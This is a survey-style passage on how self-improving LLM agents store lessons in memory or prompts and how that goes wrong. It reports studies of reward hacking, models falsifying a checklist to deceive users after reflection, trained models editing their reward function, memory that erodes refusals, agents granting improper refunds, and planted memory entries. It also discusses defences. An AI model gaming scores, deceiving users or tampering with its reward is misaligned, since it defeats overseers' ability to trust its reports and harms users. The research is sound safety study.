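The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) collects more negative results, including some in which models couldn't detect their mistakes. It treats self-correction with outside information as a separate question. That distinction matters for agent memory because a note can be based on outside information, such as a compiler error, or only on the model's own judgment.

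Newer experiments give a more mixed picture. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 models with public weights on three benchmarks. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Zhang separates the harm rate, which is the share of correct answers that revision spoils, from the recovery rate, which is the share of wrong answers that it fixes. With an initial accuracy of $\text{Acc}_0$, the change in accuracy is

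$$\Delta = (1 - \text{Acc}_0)\times\text{recovery} - \text{Acc}_0\times\text{harm}$$

If revision fixes 35% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of correct ones, it raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 71%. At an initial accuracy of 87.5% the two effects cancel, and above that revision lowers accuracy. A better model can therefore gain less from the same review, because it has more correct answers that revision can spoil.

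Revision can raise a model's overall score a lot while still making many correct answers wrong. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on school maths, but revision spoiled 19.1% of its initially correct answers. Its starting score was only about 17%, so low that part of the gain may come from a second chance to write out an answer properly.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports the most positive results. In one task, models had to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 75.6% to 93.6%, DeepSeek V3.1's from 78.6% to 92.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. It changed a correct answer to a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases. On harder reasoning and knowledge questions, it did so in up to 13.25% of cases, and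 some models got slightly worse on the multiple-choice ones.

These gains may come partly from the extra computation. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with a majority vote over several answers, which is a strong baseline. In 2023 experiments by Huang and colleagues, a majority vote over nine answers scored 88.2% on school maths, while a debate between copies of the model scored 83.0% with the same number of answers.

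The claim that models can't correct themselves is too strong for those from 2025 and 2026, which often can when they have explicit conditions to check. But the cause of a failed attempt is rarely easy to check. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six frontier models, found that a model's explanation of its own error can differ from how accurate it is in separate sessions. It also cites work by Li in which stronger models corrected a smaller share of their own errors than weaker ones, because their remaining errors were deeper.

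No one seems to have repeated the frozen-memory analysis on a frontier model from the last two years. Such a model would probably not mistake a mug for a tomato, but it might well store a plausible but wrong explanation when it can't check why it failed.

### Lessons that go out of date

A true note can later become false, most simply because the fact it records has changed. In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) tested this with 78 questions about facts that changed over several conversations, such as where someone lives. GPT-5.4 answered 92% correctly with all the relevant conversations in its context, but only 77% when it had to rely on its own notes, which it rewrote after each conversation.

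The notes could be only 300 characters long, about two sentences, so some loss was to be expected. In a smaller test with 25 questions and GPT-4.1 mini, accuracy fell from 68% to 28% when the history grew from about 2 conversations to 48, and it stayed at 28% even when the notes could be 24 times longer. In some of the published errors, the agent had not kept the fact at all, so it seems to have trouble both replacing old information and recognising what will matter later.

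Outdated strategies are harder to handle than outdated facts because they may become useful again. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Feedback Loop*, describe a dilemma between keeping and discarding. An agent that keeps every rule ends up with stale and contradictory advice in its context. An agent that deletes each rule when it fails has to learn it again when the old conditions return. They list four requirements for avoiding both problems:

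- **Evaluation by outcomes:** the system checks whether each rule helped or hurt, using what actually happened.
- **Lasting evidence:** it keeps a record of these checks for each rule, across many episodes.
- **Retirement without deletion:** it can take a rule out of use while keeping the rule and its record.
- **Rules about rules:** it has guidance on which rules take priority, how to settle conflicts and when to use none of them.

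ExpeL's vote counts meet some of these requirements, but when ExpeL edits a rule, the new wording keeps the count from votes on the old wording.

Cui and colleagues' system works in batches. A critic that is given the real outcome compares the agent's reasoning with and without the rules. A second model adds the verdict to each rule's log, where entries are never deleted, and proposes new rules. A curator then retires rules with consistently bad records and updates the guidance on how to combine the rest.

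They tested it on price charts for five large American technology companies. The agent learned from data for 2013 to 2016 and then predicted five-day price movements in 2017. The other two memory systems are their versions of approaches like Reflexion and ExpeL:

| Memory | Correct direction | Average return per trade | Largest loss from a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% | 0.16% | 34.5% |
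| Keep every rule | 46.3% | −0.08% | 35.2% |
| Score and edit rules | 51.1% | 0.14% | 24.4% |
| Full system | 56.5% | 0.33% | 13.0% |

Experience can hurt an agent's performance. The agent that kept every rule did worse than the agent with no memory. Cui and colleagues cite similar evidence from SkillsBench, a benchmark in which carefully selected instructions raised success by 16.2 points, while instructions the model wrote for itself lowered it by 1.3.

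The full system's success is less convincing because it comes from five similar shares in a mostly rising market, and the comparison doesn't include the simple strategy of always predicting a rise. Three of the system's six pieces of guidance were about recoveries after a fall, and such advice works well when prices keep rising.

The test also covers only half of the dilemma, because the memory stopped changing before the 2017 test and Cui and colleagues report no case in which old conditions returned and made a retired rule useful again. So there is some evidence that retiring bad rules helps, but none that keeping them on file does. They also didn't remove the four features one at a time, so it's unclear which mattered.

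An expiry date is a simpler fix, and Du lists periodic expiry among the safeguards for written lessons. It works for facts with a known lifetime, such as a price that holds until Friday, but is rather crude for strategies. If notes expire after nine months, an agent that prepares annual reports will lose its lessons each year before it needs them again. Du also recommends that agents prefer the newest record, rank a user's statement above their own inference, and flag contradictions for someone to resolve.

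Notes can also go out of date within minutes, when an agent undoes its own actions. Suppose it picks up a mug, makes a mistake and returns to a state saved before it picked up the mug. A note that the lamp is on desk 1 is still true if the lamp was there in the saved state, but a note that the agent is holding the mug is now false. The system in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) stores facts about how the environment works, a history of what earlier attempts achieved, and the reason the last one failed under its particular conditions. It leaves the agent's current position and possessions out of memory and takes them from the restored state. The complete method, which also chooses when and how far to go back, improved average success by up to 6.57 points over the alternatives.

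### Lessons lost in rewriting

An agent can also lose lessons that are true and current. Many systems periodically have a model summarise the memory to save space, and Du warns that each summary drops rare details. In one of his examples, an early instruction never to call the production database directly may survive one summary but disappear by the third. If each summary has an 80% chance of keeping such a detail, the detail has about a 51% chance of surviving three summaries and an 11% chance of surviving ten.

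An agent can also lose its lessons all at once. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps such as email. The agent used Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a model rewrites the whole memory after each task. At step 60, the memory had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model compressed the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% of an agent with no memory.

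Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. Their example is a single extreme case, and Dynamic Cheatsheet still beat the agent without memory on average in their experiments. But the risk applies to any method that lets a model replace its entire memory in one step, including a prompt optimiser that doesn't test the new version.

Their own method, ACE, never rewrites the whole memory. It stores lessons as separate items, each with an identification number and two counters for how often the agent marked it as helpful or harmful. An update goes like this:

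1. The agent attempts a task and marks which items were useful or misleading.
2. A model called the Reflector studies the attempt and extracts lessons.
3. Another model, the Curator, turns these lessons into a small set of new or changed items.
4. Ordinary software merges them into the memory. It adds new items and updates existing ones by number, so the rest of the memory stays exactly as it was.
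5. From time to time, the software compares items by meaning and removes duplicates.

If the Curator writes a bad summary, it damages only the items in that update. On AppWorld with DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE raised the average score from 42.4% to 59.4%, compared with 46.4% for GEPA. ACE scored 59.5% and Dynamic Cheatsheet 51.9% when both learned during the test itself, but ACE had already learned from the training tasks. Without that earlier training it scored 56.1%, so the training accounted for about half of its lead.

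Itemised edits help prevent lessons from being lost, but the lessons can still be false. When labelling financial documents without access to correct answers, ACE scored 67.3%, below the 70.7% that the model scored with no memory. ACE did well on AppWorld without correct answers, presumably because code that fails to run is reliable evidence of a mistake. The counters can also be wrong, because the agent itself decides which items were helpful, and an agent that treats a false note as true may keep marking it as helpful.

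The repairs also conflict, because a memory that never shrinks keeps outdated lessons along with good ones. ACE's memory is also longer than a GEPA prompt, but discounts for repeated text offset much of the cost. In one test with GPT-5.1, 91.8% of the input qualified for the discount, which cut the input cost by 82.6%. Zhang and colleagues add that some tasks don't need a long memory. The Game of 24, for example, may need only one reusable rule.

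### The same failures in weight training

Weight training has its own versions of these problems. The counterpart of a false note is a wrong reward. Suppose a faulty grader reverses each pass or fail with probability $\varepsilon$, regardless of the attempt. A strategy with a true success rate of $p$ then gets an average reward of

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,p$$

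With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, strategies that succeed 30% and 60% of the time get average rewards of 0.34 and 0.58. The better strategy still earns more, so training on many attempts can tolerate a fair amount of random error. A Reflexion agent doesn't average in this way. A single false failure can produce a note about a mistake the agent never made, and the note affects the next attempt. But averaging doesn't correct systematic errors. A test that always accepts a certain wrong program will mislead both methods.

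Like an agent with a false note about a service, a trained model can stop trying an option that would have worked. But the option's probability usually falls over many updates, and researchers can watch it fall. A note can stop an agent from trying the option after one bad experience.

Models that learn through weight updates can lose lessons through catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task damages performance on an old one because both depend on the same weights. Nobody can inspect the weights to find the missing lesson. A collapsed text memory is easier to spot, because a drop from 18,282 tokens to 122 could trigger an automatic warning. Restoring the previous version then brings back every lesson. Researchers can also restore an old copy of the weights, but they lose everything the model has learned since.

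| Failure in stored text | Counterpart in weight training | How to detect it in text | How to detect it in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| False lesson | Wrong or noisy rewards | Compare the note with the task and the log; retry without the note | Check a sample of the rewards by hand |
| Outdated lesson | Training data from conditions that no longer hold | Keep a dated success record for each note | Track scores on recent tasks separately |
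| Lost lesson | Catastrophic forgetting | Compare successive versions of the memory; repeat old tasks | Repeat old tasks |

Text is also much easier to repair than weights. Du notes that it's hard to find where in the weights a model stores a user's birthday, and that methods for removing such information are still immature. In a memory made of separate notes, someone can search for the birthday and delete it.

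Identifying harmful notes takes more compute, because a note can look sensible and still lower the success rate. The surest test is to run the agent with and without the note. Detecting an effect of 8 points takes about 600 attempts per condition, so testing each of the 48 maths lessons from Training-Free GRPO would take more than 29,000 attempts. That is more than GRPO used per task in the comparison with GEPA.

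## Reward hacking, tampering and oversight

Even an accurate note can lead an agent away from its task. Suppose the agent in the median task notices that the tests always use the same few lists. It writes a function that returns the expected answers for those lists without calculating them. The tests pass, and the agent stores the trick for next time. The note correctly describes how to pass the tests, but the function can't find the median of any other list. This is reward hacking, which researchers call in-context reward hacking when feedback in the context causes it without any change to the weights.

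*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* separates two quantities. $J(\pi)$ is the average quality of a policy's work by the user's real standard, and $\hat J(\pi)$ is the average score that the work gets. The clearest sign of trouble is a step at which

$$\hat J(\pi_{t+1}) > \hat J(\pi_t) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi_{t+1}) < J(\pi_t)$$

so the score rises while the work gets worse. In milder cases, the score rises and the work stays as it was. An inaccurate score doesn't have to cause either problem. A judge that gives every essay two points too many still ranks the essays correctly, so optimising its scores does no harm. Hacking requires an error that favours some answers over others, and an agent that can produce those answers.

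### How a feedback loop finds the flaw

The agent can exploit the flaw without understanding it or intending to. Suppose a model writes posts for a company, and the number of replies to each post goes into its context. It then makes the next post more like the ones that got the most replies. If angry posts attract replies, the posts get a little angrier each round, although nobody asked for anger and no single revision looks like cheating.

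Alexander Pan and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2024, with tweets and simulated readers. According to *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Jane Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), a model revised the tweets to get more engagement, and the tweets also became more toxic. That harm was a side effect the score didn't measure, whereas Jane Pan and colleagues looked for a failure of the score itself.

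### A judge in the same conversation

The experiment started with 23 college application essays written by people. A model judged each essay, giving written feedback and scores from 1 to 10 for grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality. The same model, with a different prompt, then rewrote the essay. After five rounds, people with a background in the humanities graded every version by the same criteria. Three people graded each version, and nobody graded two versions from the same sequence of revisions.

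With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose far above the human ones, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but the gap was smaller and the human scores were rising by the end.

The researchers suggest that because the writer and the judge are the same model, the essays drift towards exploiting blind spots they share. But in one of the researchers' own controls, GPT-3.5 graded each essay separately, without the earlier conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. If the essays exploited a blind spot of GPT-3.5, these scores should have been inflated too. It seems more likely that the conversation itself raised the judge's scores, perhaps because it showed the writer following the judge's advice.

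The gap was also no longer significant when the writer and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. But with 23 essays per set-up, the test could have missed a moderate gap. A simple precaution is to take the final score from a judge that hasn't seen the revisions.

A fresh judge won't solve every problem of this kind. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that training a model's weights against its own verdicts fails because a judge's verdict on an answer it has just read doesn't reliably indicate whether the answer is correct.

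### When an honest report gets a low score

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter et al., 2024) tested whether reflection can lead a model to deceive its user. In one task, the user asks whether everything on a checklist was done before an expensive experiment began. The model failed to do some items that were its job, and it's too late to do them now. It gets a reward of −1 for reporting this and 1 for making the list look complete. After a low reward, the model sees the reward, reflects on how to do better and tries again, with its earlier attempts and reflections in its context.

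GPT-4o mini never falsified the checklist in 10,000 independent attempts without reflection, but did so in 2% of runs with it. With reflection, the rates for GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview rose from near zero to as high as 97%, and the more capable models tended to learn to falsify the checklist in fewer rounds.

Retries alone can't explain the result for GPT-4o mini. It falsified the checklist in none of 10,000 attempts, which puts the rate per attempt below about 0.03% (with 95% confidence). At that rate, ten independent attempts would produce a falsified checklist in at most 0.3% of runs, so the feedback in the context must have changed what the model tried.

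However, the task offered no honest way to get a high reward. The instructions also said that scores reward helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, so the model could take a low score for an honest report as a sign that it had misunderstood the request. In some runs it tried to complete the missing items instead. The experiment shows that a bad reward can lead a model that is honest by default to act dishonestly, but not how often agents cheat when honest work can also earn a high reward. In the most serious task, where a model could edit the code that calculated its reward, reflection alone never led it to do so.

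McKee-Reid and colleagues used reflection to collect high-scoring attempts at the easier tasks, then trained GPT-4o mini on them. In two of three runs, the trained model sometimes changed its reward function even without reflecting first, which it had not done before training. It never did so when they collected the attempts without reflection, but this comparison is weak because two of those three runs ended early with too few successful attempts to train on. Still, a company that trains on its agents' best-scoring attempts could make a trick learned in context persist in the trained model.

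### Prompts that please the grader

A hack in an optimised prompt affects every task that uses the prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a case from a production system that looks for defects and explains its findings. A rewritten prompt had the model use vocabulary that the judge scored highly, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change. In a separate incident, wrong labels led the optimiser to delete correct compliance rules from a prompt.

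*PREFPO* introduces a rival to TextGrad and reports that TextGrad gamed the evaluation criteria in 86% of cases, compared with 37% for the new method. The new method's developers made this comparison themselves, so the exact ratio deserves some caution, but 37% is a high rate to report for one's own system.

The usual safeguard is a second measure hidden from the optimiser, like the precision figure in the defect system. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* does this with three frontier models in five agent configurations, comparing the easily computed score that an agent optimises with results on held-out tasks.

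Another option is to repair the scoring criteria. In *Specification Self-Correction*, Gallego prompts a model to answer under criteria that may be faulty, criticise its answer, and then correct the criteria. This could help when the fault is an obvious mistake. But it lets the model rewrite the standard it has to meet, so a person should check the new version.

### Memory that weakens safe behaviour

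Even successful experience on ordinary tasks can make an agent less safe. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself, without an attacker. In their main memory experiment, an agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through real software bugs for three rounds and summarised its strategies. They then gave it requests for harmful code, with the strategies in its context:

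| Agent | Refused | Harmful request succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| With strategies from the bug fixes | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| Same, told to treat memories as reference only | 66.9% | 13.1% |

Refusals fell by 45 percentage points, although the strategies came from legitimate work. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose by only 20 points, so the agent apparently often tried to comply and failed.

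It isn't clear what in the strategies caused this. Shao and colleagues didn't report a control with irrelevant text of the same length. Such text can also change an agent's behaviour, as the experiments with falsified lessons showed. Perhaps any long block about solving coding problems makes a model more likely to treat the next request as another coding problem.

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a misleading memory in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. One medical agent had earned such feedback by reassuring people and suggesting deep breathing, and it gave the same advice to a user who had been shot. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The leading models followed the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases, with GPT-5 the least susceptible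 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the most. Without the memory, none of the models did anything unsafe.

Reminding the models that memories were only for reference lowered the average unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%. The researchers designed the histories to mislead, so these rates show how easily a bad history misleads a model, but not how often real use would produce one.

A simulation of 100 customer conversations gives some idea of how reward hacking might develop. The agent, running on Qwen2.5-72B, answered ten test questions after every ten conversations. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. The simulation tested one agent with ten questions at a time, so the timing means little, but the log shows the event that probably caused the change.

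Self-training the weights also made models less safe in these experiments, but the decline was gradual and left no such record. One model scored 59.5% on a safety benchmark after self-training, and extra safety training raised its score only to 62.75%. An operator can at least delete an unsafe memory, but the agent then also loses everything useful it has learned.

### Who can write to the memory

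Anyone who can write to an agent's memory can deliberately influence what it does later, even without access to the model or to the conversations in which the effect appears. Tayal and colleagues list this among the risks of stored feedback, because an injected memory can change behaviour across sessions. Du warns that one bad entry, whether planted or mistaken, can contaminate the memory for many steps. Prompt optimisers are similarly vulnerable, because small corruptions in their feedback can spread from one revision to the next, according to *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2025).

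One defence is to record where each note came from, such as a user, a web page, a tool or the agent's own reflection, along with the date and the attempt that produced it. If a source proves unreliable, someone can then find and remove everything that came from it. The record has to survive editing, so when a model merges five notes into one rule, the rule should keep all five sources. Otherwise a stranger's claim will look like the agent's own conclusion.

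Operators can also limit who may change which notes. In the simulated bank, a customer's messages could be allowed to change notes about that customer but not the rules for everyone. This is harder than ordinary access control because the agent usually writes the notes itself after reading outside text, so an outsider without write permission can still affect what it stores. The limit should depend on where the information came from as well as who wrote it.

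The third defence is to keep new notes in a separate store until a person or a program has reviewed them. Shao and colleagues recommend running safety tests on any changed component before it goes live, and having a person review any change to the agent's basic goals or safety limits. They also recommend a log that nobody can alter and a tested way to return to an earlier version. These precautions are sensible, but Shao and colleagues present them as a checklist and don't test how much they would reduce the harm.

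### Whether an optimised prompt reveals the exploit

Reviewing text before use only works if a reviewer can recognise a problem by reading it. Biddulph and colleagues tested this in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, using GEPA in three settings with deliberately flawed rewards. The first rewarded the model for following hints to wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. The second rewarded it for agreeing with the false beliefs of trusting users, but not with those of sceptical ones. In the third, the model built chains of words and criticised its own work, and could get a higher reward by hiding the flaws.

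For comparison, they trained models on the same rewards with reinforcement learning. They then checked whether GEPA's prompts and the reasoning that the trained models wrote before answering described the exploit. In all three settings, the prompts did so more consistently than the reasoning at similar rates of hacking. One prompt had the model check a user's history for signs of blind trust, then confirm or debunk the user's suspicion depending on what it found. The trained models very rarely mentioned that they were treating the two kinds of user differently.

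The researchers had chosen exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning about them in writing, which somewhat favoured the prompts. The comparison is still relevant because reading a model's reasoning is least useful for exploits of this kind.

They then had a model remove only the description of the exploit from the prompts. Hacking generally fell and true performance improved, which suggests that the description had at least partly caused the hacking.

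There were also some failures. In an early version of the word game, the model left out its self-criticism even before optimisation. GEPA had no need to add an instruction for this, so the prompt might not have mentioned it. A clean prompt therefore doesn't mean that the agent is honest, because the model can hack out of a habit in its weights. In a few other cases, the editing model deleted the main description of the exploit, but leftover phrases still led to some hacking. In two of the three settings, no prompt earned as much reward as weight training, so weight training may have taught the model strategies that GEPA couldn't put into words.

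### Readable text with unexpected effects

Optimised prompts can be unreadable. *RLPrompt* (2022) used reinforcement learning to search for effective prompts, and they tended to be gibberish. Some of them also worked on other models. Methods in which a language model writes the prompt, such as GEPA, normally produce ordinary sentences, and Biddulph and colleagues never saw a completely unintelligible prompt. But readable prompts can still be tedious to check. In the *PREFPO* comparison, existing optimisers produced prompts up to 14.7 times as long as the originals, or prompts with 34% repeated content.

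The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect. Here, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* draws a useful contrast with choosing the highest-scoring of $n$ answers. That method can move the model's behaviour only so far from the original:

$$\text{KL} \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is 0 if they are identical. If an agent samples four answers and picks the best, the distribution of its chosen answers has a KL divergence of at most about 0.64 from the original. The length of a prompt doesn't set a comparable limit on how much it changes an agent's behaviour. A rule that edits must be short makes them easier to read but doesn't make them safe, because adding "approve every request" changes behaviour far more than adding a page of advice on politeness.

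Steps that are harmless on their own can also be unsafe in combination. In an experiment by Shao and colleagues, an optimiser redesigned the steps a frozen Qwen2.5-72B followed to write code. The new workflow made three independent attempts and then combined them into one answer. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, apparently because the final step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed were often the most harmful. Nothing in the design mentioned harmful code, so a reviewer would probably have approved it.

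The same can happen when an agent reuses something in a new setting. In another example, an agent made a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

A reviewer can't check every combination of notes. If an agent has 500 notes and retrieves five at a time, there are about 255 billion possible sets. The agent would never retrieve most of them, but those it does retrieve could still be far too many to review by hand.

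### Testing an agent whose memory changes

Safety tests usually examine a model before its release. If the model and prompt stay fixed, people use the same system that was tested. An agent that keeps learning changes its memory after the tests, so the results may no longer apply. Weight training raises the same issue, but new weights are normally a separate release, whereas a memory can change after every conversation.

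Testing each new version takes many runs if the failures are rare. If a note makes the agent act unsafely in 1% of cases, 100 independent tests will all miss the problem 37% of the time, and it takes about 300 to bring this down to 5%. Running that many tests after every customer conversation would be impractical.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes changes to prompts and memory as faster and easier to reverse than changes to weights. But the speed makes testing harder, and reversing a change only helps after someone notices the problem. In the refund simulation, with a test every ten conversations, a harmful rule could affect up to ten customers before a test caught it. Restoring the old memory would remove the rule but wouldn't recover the money.

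A practical compromise is to update the memory in batches. The agent works with an approved version while new notes accumulate separately, and the operator tests the combined memory before releasing it. One set of 300 tests can then cover a week of notes. The agent learns more slowly, and a user's correction on Monday may not take effect until the following week. Notes about a single user could take effect sooner, since a bad one mostly harms only that user, but rules that apply to everyone should wait for the tests.
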